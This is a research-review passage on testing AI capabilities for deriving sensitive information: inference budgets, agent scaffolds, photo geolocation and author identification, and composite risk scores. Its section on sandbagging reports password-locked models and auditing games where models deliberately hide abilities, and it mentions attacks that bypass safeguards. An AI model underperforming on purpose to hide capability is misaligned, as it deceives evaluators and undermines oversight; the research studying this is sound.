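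*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers well when prompted in a given way, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it answer well. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting in a French-English dictionary is not, because a reasonable prompt can't supply the capability itself. Under this definition, it is hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might work.

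Tests of derivation need the same limit. If the prompt mentions the author's employer and home town, the model may well produce the right name, but the tester will have done part of the inference.

### AISI's study of larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much AISI's test results improve with more tokens, more attempts and feedback. The study covers seven benchmarks and 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI took five of the benchmarks. For the other two, which test hacking, the researchers reused earlier AISI results from ten models on one benchmark and five on the other.

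In the main experiment, every model ran in the same simple agent software and had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. When the text grew too long for the model to process at once, the software replaced the older parts with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended early if it kept submitting essentially the same one. In half of the runs, the software reported whether each answer was correct or, for the medical benchmark, its score. In the other half, it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. Each model made five runs per task under each condition.

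The table shows average gains in percentage points. The first gain comes from raising the token budget from the usual level to the largest tested. The last two columns show the gains from submitting further answers after the first.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain from budget | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
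| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

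The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 of its problems, and 11.7 points is fewer than two problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small, but their usual token budgets were already large, so tokens may still matter considerably there. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this line of research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25 percent.

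HealthBench is an exception. In a single run, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. But when the researchers split the full budget into ten separate runs and counted the best result, the share of HealthBench tasks that models passed rose from 50 to 78 percent. In the same comparison, Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42 to 61 percent, and the other three benchmarks rose by 3 to 6 percentage points.

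To judge whether a budget was large enough, McFadyen and colleagues calculated how steeply the score was still rising at the end:

slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 40 percent with 5 million tokens and 43 percent with 10 million, the slope is 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10 points. The researchers treated any slope below 1 point as a plateau. On AISI's short hacking exercises, none of the ten models had plateaued at 50 million tokens.

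### Larger budgets and the apparent pace of progress

About 8 percent of those hacking exercises were solved only in runs of 10 million tokens or more. A longer exercise called The Last Ones simulates a network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI also estimated each model's 80 percent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At the frontier, the horizon for hacking rose from about 2 hours with a token budget of 2.5 million to about 14 hours with 50 million. Tasks that take a person longer also take an agent more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

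Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the budget also affects the measured rate of progress. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier used the smaller budget to estimate that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. A trend 60 percent steeper would mean doubling every 2.9 months, though the two estimates cover different periods. These are averages, and newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks.

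Large token budgets are affordable for a single target. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 report on joint work with the security company Irregular, gives an average cost of about $10 for a 50-million-token run and a maximum of less than $60. Testing is more expensive because it needs many tasks and several runs of each. In the same report, success rates rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled, so each further gain of that size cost twice as much as the one before.

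Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This cost is high when the budget is too small for almost any run to succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as models spend tokens on runs that have already gone wrong.

### When the model cannot check its answer

AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit, and little where feedback is weak or absent. The hacking results should therefore apply well to finding software flaws, and probably to cipher attacks that don't take too much compute to run.

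A guess at an author's name, a photograph's location or a redacted passage is harder to check. A model can look for contradictions, such as a candidate who was abroad on the date in question, but usually nothing confirms the answer. The closest test in AISI's study is Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, which models also took without tools. Larger budgets still raised scores there by 8.3 points, compared with 15.5 points with feedback. Lermen and colleagues also identified many more account owners at the same precision after adding a reasoning step, although the model got no feedback on whether a name was right.

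The 8.3 points probably overstate what a user would gain. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any submitted answer was correct, including one the model later abandoned. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and furthest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. In a small pilot, a second model that picked the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

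Counting any correct attempt can make a weak ability look strong. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that names the right author 10 percent of the time would succeed at least once in ten attempts 65 percent of the time. Its precision would still be only 10 percent, so most of its guesses would name someone who did not write the text.

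Ten guesses are much more useful to someone who can check them, such as Klein's intelligence analysts or an attacker with one of Bricman's published hashes. On Humanity's Last Exam, feedback on whether an answer was correct made the gain from resubmitting 2.7 times as large. A test of derivation should therefore report scores with and without feedback, and state how many guesses it allowed.

### Agents and tools for locating photographs

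Few studies have compared weak and strong elicitation on the same derivation task. *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did so for locating photographs, using 1,000 pictures from Flickr. It compared OpenAI's o3 answering a plain question with o3 working inside an agent. The agent first rates how hard a picture is to locate, then chooses among several tools and tries again if the answer looks incomplete. The tools include cropping the picture to its most informative parts, reusing prompts that worked on similar pictures, and reverse image search, which finds similar pictures on the web.

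| Difficulty | Pictures | Right country, plain | Right country, agent | No answer, plain | No answer, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 269 | 74.0% | 77.3% | 21.9% | 18.6% |
| Moderate | 281 | 60.1% | 57.7% | 29.2% | 26.3% |
| Difficult | 349 | 35.5% | 40.1% | 45.8% | 22.6% |
| Very difficult | 97 | 25.8% | 28.9% | 55.7% | 28.9% |

The remaining four pictures were too hard for either version. Across all 1,000 pictures, the agent raised the share placed in the right country only slightly, from about 52 to 54 percent.

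The agent mainly made o3 answer more often. On the difficult pictures, o3 gave an answer for 54 percent when asked plainly and for 77 percent inside the agent, but the share of all these pictures it got right rose by less than 5 points. Precision, the share of its answers that were correct, therefore fell from about 65 to 52 percent.

Adding tools sometimes lowered accuracy. Reverse image search alone raised the share of difficult pictures placed in the right city from 9.7 to 12.3 percent. But it lowered the share of moderate ones placed in the right country from 60.1 to 50.9 percent, because similar-looking pictures can come from different places. Reusing earlier prompts lowered accuracy on the very difficult pictures from 25.8 to 15.5 percent. A tester who added one tool, saw the score drop and stopped there would have underestimated the model's capability.

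The researchers argue that memorized pictures cannot explain the agent's advantage, because both versions used the same model. That is reasonable, but the agent may sometimes have found the answer written down, since the test pictures came from a public site and the agent read captions and other details on the web pages its image search found. On DoxBench, the newer set of photographs from California, the agent improved accuracy on pictures with few clues and slightly reduced it on some with many conflicting clues.

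Shi and colleagues found a larger effect with a different model, GPT-5 mini. A structured procedure and web search more than doubled the share of pictures it placed within 1 km of the correct location. The elicitation gap for photographs therefore depends a good deal on the model, the pictures and the distance that counts as correct.

### Agents and tools for naming authors

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) makes a similar comparison for text. It used an agent based on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, to identify who had written news articles. The agent first collected a list of possible authors, then compared the article with samples of each one's writing.

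When the model had to find 20 candidates through web search and its own knowledge, its list included the true author for 1.2 percent of 1,000 articles. With a prepared database of journalists and their earlier articles, its list included the true author for 78.1 percent. The method of comparing texts also affected the results. The model tended to describe the styles as different when asked directly whether two articles were by the same person, even when both were ordinary formal news writing. It did better when the software first calculated statistics such as average sentence length and the number of distinct words.

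The researchers measured this second step with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. In recognizing one particular author's work, guessing would score about 0.5. The direct question scored 0.68 with 500 samples of the author's writing, and the version with statistics scored 0.83. Most of the benefit from adding samples came from the first 300.

On the full task, the GPT-4.1 agent never named the right author when it had web search but not the database. With the database, its first guess was right for 7.8 percent of articles, or 4.2 percent if it used the direct question. A tester who tried only web search would have reported that GPT-4.1 could not do the task.

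It is debatable whether the database counts as elicitation, since it supplies a list of suspects and samples of their work. The researchers built it from other articles in the same news collection as the test articles. An employer looking for a whistleblower would have something similar, but a stranger reading an anonymous column might not. The result is also specific to an older model. The best model that Desai and colleagues tested named more than half of the anonymous reviewers without such help.

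### The choice of agent software

The program around a model, often called a scaffold or harness, controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and when it stops. The following comparisons show how much the program alone can change a score, though none of them involved deriving secrets.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three agent designs on 139 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the first design, the model alternated between thinking and acting in a simple loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third wrote a complete plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 percent with the first design and 84 percent with the second.

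The 28-point difference excludes runs that a technical fault interrupted, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simple loop also had different tools from the other two designs, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.5's score varied by only about 6 points on the same questions. The most capable Anthropic model gained the most on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the design.

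Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that for long tasks, the software around the model (the harness) often matters more than the choice among leading models. In one comparison they cite, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-Bench Pro when all used the same harness, while changing the harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent with a harness designed for software tasks and 34 percent with a general-purpose one.

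Other evidence shows smaller effects. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models on 36 research tasks, each with three agent programs. Overall results were similar across programs, and the models ranked in the same order with each one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that scores on a software benchmark varied between programs by 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by only about 4 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The survey used published scores, not a controlled comparison.

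The results are consistent if the choice of software matters most when one of the programs suits the task badly. The programs in *Beyond Final Scores* were all mature coding agents, whereas the largest gaps involve a basic or general-purpose design. Tests of derivation are more likely to use a program that suits the task badly, because few people have spent years refining agents that identify strangers. Those who do build good ones may not describe them. Lermen and colleagues withheld theirs to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't judge how much better another agent might do.

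### What published evaluations disclose

Many papers leave out such details without any safety reason. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026, revised September) audited 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other fields, 4,766 of them in full text. Of the full-text papers that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, only 21 percent reported whether reasoning was switched on. Only 5.6 percent of papers on models that can use tools reported whether the model had any.

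The models were often outdated as well. Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the abstracts nevertheless stated conclusions about AI in general.

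The size of the gap is uncertain because more than four-fifths of the papers did not state when the tests took place. For those papers, the researchers usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. Other assumptions gave median gaps from 3.8 to 14.8 points, and the median was 3.52 points for the 746 papers with a stated date and a rated model. The audit shows that readers often cannot tell whether a failure reflects the current state of AI, an older model or a test with reasoning switched off. It doesn't show that old models explain the reported failures, because papers with negative conclusions did not use clearly weaker models than papers with positive ones.

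### Models that hide what they can do

The techniques above assume that the model is trying to perform well. A model that hides its ability during a test is sandbagging. To study whether testers could overcome sandbagging, Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to restore the hidden ability by fine-tuning without the password.

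Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored most of the ability. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single correct example could be enough, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Fine-tuning was less reliable when the demonstrations were often wrong.

Detecting a model that hides its ability is harder than getting it to show that ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, two of which performed badly on purpose, and a second team try to find them. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and inspecting the models' internal activity, the second team had identified one of the two, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, up from one.

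Training on one correct demonstration from the same test fully restored the scores of both sandbagging models. It also raised the scores of some honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training on demonstrations from other tests, where the models had not been sandbagging, did not help.

These models were trained directly to underperform, and it might be harder to elicit the full ability of a model that underperformed strategically without such training. The remedy also requires correct demonstrations to train on. An examiner can easily collect accounts with known owners or photographs with known locations. But a correct answer to a classified weapons question would itself be secret, and no demonstration exists for a cryptographic flaw that nobody has found. Cryptographers could use old, published flaws instead, but training on those may or may not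 reveal an ability that the model hides only for new ones.

Extra training also makes it harder to tell what a test measures, because it can add knowledge as well as draw out ability. Treutlein and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a model on the distances from which it inferred a city. A tester should therefore report what the training material contained and how much an ordinary model gained from it.

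### How much elicitation is enough?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) defines the goal of elicitation as finding what a model can do with roughly the effort that a motivated bad actor would make. It calls trying harder than any likely attacker "likely too conservative", since some further improvement is always possible. It describes the right amount of effort as an open question.

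The standard is hard to apply without saying who the attacker is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's policy that ties elicitation to the resources of the attackers it considers. The reviewers credit the company for this, but want it to state what resources it assumes. AISI's guidance proposes distinguishing attackers by technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing.

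People who use AI to derive sensitive information differ widely in their resources. A stalker may have one photograph, an ordinary chatbot and one evening. An intelligence service may have private databases, specialists who can check guesses, and enough money for thousands of long runs. A test limited to the stalker's resources is weak evidence of what the intelligence service could do, while a test that elicits close to the model's full capability may overstate what the stalker could do.

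Testers have reason to measure close to a model's maximum capability, partly because attackers' options improve quickly. The DeepMind paper itself mentions a security benchmark on which researchers improved a model's score up to twentyfold with tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. If someone discovers such a technique after a model's release, a test based on what attackers could do earlier will have understated the risk. AISI adds that falling token prices make expensive capabilities available to more people over time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a middle position, recommending that testers try "reasonably foreseeable" improvements, such as tools and fine-tuning, on versions of the model that do not refuse.

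Reporting results across a range of budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, removes part of the disagreement. The low end of the resulting curve would show what almost anyone could do, and the high end what a well-funded group could do. But the curve covers only token budgets, so it would not have shown the effect of Zhang and Zhang's database or of a better agent. Someone must also still decide which point on the curve should trigger stricter safeguards.

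The choice of which elicitation techniques to test against should depend on whether the developer can restrict the model after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards when a new technique appears, so testing against current attackers with some margin may be enough if it keeps testing. Once anyone can download the model, the company cannot recall it, so before release it has to test for techniques attackers haven't discovered yet.

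## Arguments for and against a single score

A regulator may have a model's results for naming authors, locating photographs and finding software flaws, each measured at several token budgets, and still have to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company may release the model. A composite score, which combines the results of several tests into one number, would make that easier. The scores discussed below were designed to measure general ability or the risk of misuse rather than derivation, but anyone designing a derivation score would face the same choices.

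### Scores for capability

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Gringras and Salahshoor used to show how outdated the models in many papers were. It assumes that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a number a for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

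A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Epoch estimates the capabilities and difficulties together from results on many benchmarks, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that the results of models in between link the two.

The formula gives each model a single capability score, C, so it predicts that two models with the same C will do equally well on every benchmark. If one of them were unusually good at recognizing writing styles, the index would treat this as noise.

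METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses a time horizon instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then fitted a curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how quickly the success rate falls as t grows, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model should complete 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks.

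An hour of skilled work is easier to interpret than a point on an index, but the unit doesn't suit every kind of derivation. Perhaps no person could reliably identify Kelsey Piper from 125 words of an unpublished draft, however long they had, so that task may have no human time to measure.

Both scores measure capability. Neither reflects how often a model refuses or how much harm its answers could do.

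### Scores for risk

The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, publishes a Risk Index from 0 to 100, on which lower is safer. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, it is the average of six tests:

risk index = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆) / 6

The tests cover answering dual-use virology questions, giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards, overconfidence on difficult exam questions, giving false answers under pressure, strategic deception in text-based scenarios, and harmful actions in text-based games. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result, 33.6, in late 2025.

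Most of these tests measure propensity or the strength of safeguards, and none measures derivation. Equal weights also create odd trade-offs. If a model's virology result got worse by 30 points, the index would rise by 5, but a 30-point improvement in overconfidence would cancel that rise. The same organization ranks capability separately. Gemini 3 Pro came first in that ranking and ninth on the Risk Index, so a capability score cannot stand in for a risk score.

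Concordia AI, a safety organization in Beijing, tracks models from 15 developers and keeps separate risk indices for cyber offense, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, gives each model a capability score and a safety score but does not state the formula for the indices. Over the year to late 2025, the highest index rose by 31 percent for cyber offense, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control.

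A more elaborate risk score comes from Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, a benchmark of 2,400 hazardous questions in 12 disciplines. They call it the DeHarm-Score:

score = severity × answered × (executability + net-new risk) / 8

Severity runs from 1 to 5 and depends only on the question. "Answered" is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it responds. Executability, from 1 to 4, measures whether someone could act on the response. Net-new risk, also from 1 to 4, measures how hard it would be to find the information in public sources or piece it together from them. Net-new risk comes closer to measuring derivation than anything in the other indices, because it accounts for the mosaic effect, the assembling of scattered public facts. But it doesn't show whether the model assembled the facts itself or recalled someone else's summary.

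Quite different responses can get the same score. A useless response to a question of the highest severity scores 5 × (1 + 1) / 8 = 1.25. So does a fully workable response to a question of severity 2 that adds nothing to public knowledge, since 2 × (4 + 1) / 8 is also 1.25. Refusals have an even larger effect, as these results show:

| Model | Questions refused | Average score, all questions | Average score, answered questions |
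|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.2% | 0.60 | 3.37 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 81.4% | 0.63 | 3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 1.44 | 1.78 |
| o3 Deep Research | 45.0% | 1.60 | 2.93 |

Across all questions, o3 had the lowest score of the 31 systems tested, but when it did answer, its responses were among the most harmful. An attacker who knew how to get around refusals would prefer o3 to GPT-5.4, although the overall score ranks o3 as much safer. The research agent built on o3 scored 168 percent higher than o3 because it refused less often, even though its answers were somewhat less harmful on average.

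These averages need some caution because the models answered different questions, and the ones o3 answered may not be typical. The numbers also don't fit the formula. With o3's average ratings of 3.23 for executability and 2.05 for net-new risk, its score for answered questions could be at most 5 × (3.23 + 2.05) / 8 = 3.30, even if every question had the highest severity. The paper reports 3.37. Most of the other models' scores show a similar discrepancy, so comparisons between models may well hold, but the absolute values are doubtful.

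### A grade for people who must decide

Organizations that publish a single number usually do so to help non-specialists who have to make a decision. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) give this reason in *AILUMINATE* for the top-level grade in their benchmark, which the industry consortium MLCommons runs. The grade is meant for people deciding whether to release, buy or permit a system.

AILuminate covers 12 categories of hazard, including indiscriminate weapons and privacy. A system's score is the percentage of its responses that break the benchmark's rules. Dividing this by the score of a reference system gives a ratio:

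ratio = share of unsafe responses / reference system's share of unsafe responses

A ratio of up to 0.5 is "Very Good", up to 1.5 is "Good", up to 3 is "Fair", and anything higher is "Poor". "Excellent" requires at most 0.1 percent unsafe responses, regardless of the reference system's results.

Suppose the reference system gives 2 percent unsafe responses in every category. A new system gives 1 percent in eleven categories and 12 percent in the weapons category. If each category has the same number of prompts, the new system's overall rate is about 1.9 percent, and its grade is "Good". For weapons alone, its rate is six times the reference system's, and its grade is "Poor". A buyer who looked only at the overall grade would miss the worrying weapons result.

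AILuminate avoids the worst problems of a single score by also publishing a grade for each hazard. Someone who wants a quick answer can read the overall grade, and a specialist can read the hazard grades. This works only if whoever makes the decision knows when the overall grade is not enough.

The other common reason for a composite is to compare results over time, and here the choice of scale matters. AILuminate's reference comes from the two best-scoring small, openly available models, which MLCommons expects to improve. If the reference rate in the example fell from 2 to 1 percent, the new system would drop from "Good" to "Fair" without having changed. This scale suits a buyer who wants to know what is achievable today better than a regulator who wants to know whether the danger is growing.

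A change in the method can cause the same confusion. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported in a headline in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter that its risk indices had risen severalfold. It had launched version 2.0 of its platform the month before. Unless it rescored the older models with the new version, readers cannot tell how much of the rise came from the models.

### Do abilities rise together?

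If models that are good at one task are nearly always good at the others, one number can summarize many tests with little loss of information. Researchers check this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to the standard benchmark scores of dozens of openly available models. The first component accounted for about 80 percent of the variation, and the first three for about 97 percent. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found a first component that explained roughly three-quarters of the variation in benchmark scores. Models that scored higher on this component also tended to score higher on WMDP, the proxy test of hazardous knowledge.

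Safety scores can show the same pattern. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists eight models' scores in four categories of risk. The correlations between categories range from 0.89 to 0.99, and a single component accounts for about 95 percent of the variation. A model's average could therefore be used to predict most of its category scores fairly well.

However, an average can hide how models compare on a particular kind of risk. Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1 and GLM-4.5-Air averaged 0.40, 0.48 and 0.55, which suggests that GLM was clearly the safest of the three. But they scored 0.30, 0.28 and 0.29 on system and operational risks, so a company worried about that category would have no reason to prefer GLM.

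Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) reached a conclusion less favorable to a single score in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling) described the results better than one. The first component can still be large, because it can explain most of the variation simply when the sample ranges from small, weak models to large, strong ones. The remaining differences matter more to a regulator, who usually has to compare a few leading models released within months of each other.

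Results on derivation point the same way. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 named anonymous reviewers two and a half times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol, a gap that a general capability score would not predict between two leading models. None of the studies described so far tested the same models on all three tasks of naming authors, locating photographs and finding flaws, so the size of any common factor for derivation is unknown.

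Abilities can also improve at the same time but at very different speeds. According to Concordia's summary, the best score rose in a year from 55.4 to 91.7 on a test of exploiting software flaws, and from 68.9 to 88.0 on a test of knowledge related to cyberattacks. Scores on the chemical part of WMDP rose only slightly.

Developers can also deliberately make a model's knowledge of one subject diverge from its general ability. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered medicine out of the training data, their models lost medical knowledge but hardly any general knowledge. A score based on the general factor would have overestimated what those models knew about medicine. It would underestimate what a model knew about a dangerous subject if someone had fine-tuned the model on that subject.

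The common factor is therefore better evidence for using a general index to prompt further tests than for using it to judge a model's ability to derive sensitive information. A jump in general capability is a good reason to repeat the expensive derivation tests. Skipping them is risky even when general capability has changed little, since a specialized ability may have grown unnoticed.

### How averages hide extremes

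Two hypothetical models are tested in three domains, each scored from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a more dangerous ability. Model A scores 40 in all three, while Model B scores 10, 10 and 100. The table shows four ways of combining these scores.

| Method | Calculation for model B | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | cube root of 10 × 10 × 100 | 40 | about 22 |
| Arithmetic mean | (10 + 10 + 100) / 3 | 40 | 40 |
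| Root mean square | square root of (10² + 10² + 100²) / 3 | 40 | about 58 |
| Maximum | largest of 10, 10 and 100 | 40 | 100 |

The ordinary average rates the models as equal. If the third domain is finding flaws in widely used software, few people would agree.

Economists who build composite indicators call this problem compensability, which means that a high result in one area makes up for a low one in another. They often recommend the geometric mean to limit it. The United Nations adopted the geometric mean for its Human Development Index in 2010, so that a country could not fully offset poor health with a high income. In a score for danger, the geometric mean has the opposite of the desired effect. It makes model B look half as dangerous as model A because it penalizes uneven results, even though the unevenness is what makes model B dangerous.

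A root mean square or a maximum gives more weight to high scores. The maximum suits a regulator who thinks one catastrophic ability is enough to block a release, but it would give model B the same score as a model with 100 in all three domains. It is also sensitive to measurement error, since the highest of many noisy results is likely to be too high by chance.

Weights matter as much as the method, because whoever chooses them can determine which model ranks as more dangerous on the same test results. If the third domain has weight w and the other two share the rest, model B's weighted average is 10 + 90w, while model A's is always 40. Model B therefore ranks as more dangerous only if w is above one-third.

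The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends recalculating an index under other reasonable weights and methods to see whether the ranking changes. The ranking of these two models changes immediately. If a ranking stayed the same under every reasonable choice, the objection about arbitrary weights would be much weaker.

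### Harms without a common unit

Weighting each domain in a single score implies a judgment about how bad each harm is relative to the others. Someone who combines scores for deanonymization and weapons knowledge has to decide how many exposed whistleblowers are as bad as a slightly higher chance of a chemical attack, and no measurement can determine that number.

The usual reply is that people make such trade-offs anyway, and a formula at least makes them visible. *SciHazard* contains some evidence for this. Three doctoral candidates rated model responses to 173 high-risk questions. Their agreement on the overall harm of each response was 0.568, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed much more closely on executability (0.811) and net-new risk (0.768). Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the unstated weights that each expert applied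 when judging harm as a whole. If so, readers who aren't given a composite score will still apply weights of their own.

Scores that the researchers calculated from the separate ratings agreed most closely, at 0.832. Part of this agreement probably arises because the formula multiplies every expert's ratings by the same severity level, which makes the results more alike. Three language models had mostly settled that level beforehand. High agreement shows that people applied the formula consistently, but not that the formula weighs harms correctly.

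Probability could be a common unit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, launched in 2026, asks a group of AI models every week for the probability of various catastrophes, including biological and cyber ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that quantitative risk tiers could give a shared scale for comparing risks and benefits, but thinks measuring the benefits needs much more work.

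A probability of catastrophe would let a regulator compare the risk of a bioweapon with the risk of an attack on a power grid. It would leave out most of the harms in the experiments on anonymous accounts, where the victim is one person. Forecasts of rare events are also hard to check, because years may pass without such an event.

There is also no agreed way to get from a test result to a probability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explores Bayesian networks, which break an attack into linked steps and give each a probability. Test results can then inform the estimates for individual steps. A later paper with the same first two authors, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), compares two leading approaches, draws on a workshop of 22 experts, and sets out an agenda of open questions.

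Many organizations use categories instead of probabilities. A risk matrix is a grid that sorts hazards by likelihood and severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such grids can rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose a matrix labels any value below 0.5 "low". A hazard with a probability of 0.49 and a severity of 0.49 has an expected harm of 0.24 and falls in the low-low cell. Another with a probability of 0.51 and a severity of 0.10 has an expected harm of only 0.05, but the matrix rates it as worse because its probability counts as high.

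Cox calculated that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Matrices perform worst when more likely hazards tend to be less severe. Hazards from sensitive information often follow this pattern. Models already identify people from their writing quite often, while they would rarely help someone build a novel weapon, but the harm would be far greater if they did.

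Coarse categories can still be useful for deciding what to examine next. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an index that placed 15 specialized biology tools in an "Amber" band, which means they warrant individual assessment. If a tool is in the wrong band, staff spend time on an unnecessary assessment or start a needed one late, but the final decision doesn't depend on the band.

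### Effort, secrecy and gaming

A composite score inherits the weaknesses of the tests it combines. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models. Averaging several such benchmarks may cancel some random error, but it doesn't correct a test that measures the wrong thing.

*SciHazard* describes such a test, in which researchers added safety warnings to harmful responses without changing the harmful content. Scores from StrongReject, an established automated grader, fell by 54 percent, while the DeHarm-Score fell by 4 percent. When the researchers altered critical values so that the instructions would no longer work, the DeHarm-Score fell by 27 percent, but scores from graders that gave one overall rating barely changed. An index built on those graders would have rated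 a broken procedure about as dangerous as a working one.

Elicitation can also change how models rank, not just their scores. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models with and without attacks designed to bypass their safeguards. Llama models seemed robust when asked directly, but their rate of unsafe responses rose severalfold or more under attack, while the rates of some Claude models fell. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds of optimization. A single score therefore describes a model at one level of elicitation effort, which the publisher has to specify.

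A fixed standard of effort, with the same tools, token budget and number of attempts for every model, would make the comparison fairer. Each model's result would be a lower bound on its ability. One standard may still suit some models better than others, as the comparisons of agent software showed.

A single score can also mislead when some results are secret. Suppose a model scores 30 out of 100 in each of two public domains, and its score in a third, classified domain is unknown. Its average across all three could be anything from 20 to 53. Leaving out the third domain gives an average of 30, which readers may mistake for the average across all three.

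Officials could calculate the average themselves and publish it without the secret result. But if the other two results were public, both were 30, and the published average was 40, anyone could work out that the secret result was 3 × 40 − 30 − 30 = 60. To keep it secret, officials would have to publish a broad band instead of an exact average, or keep the weights secret as well, and outsiders could not check the score in either case.

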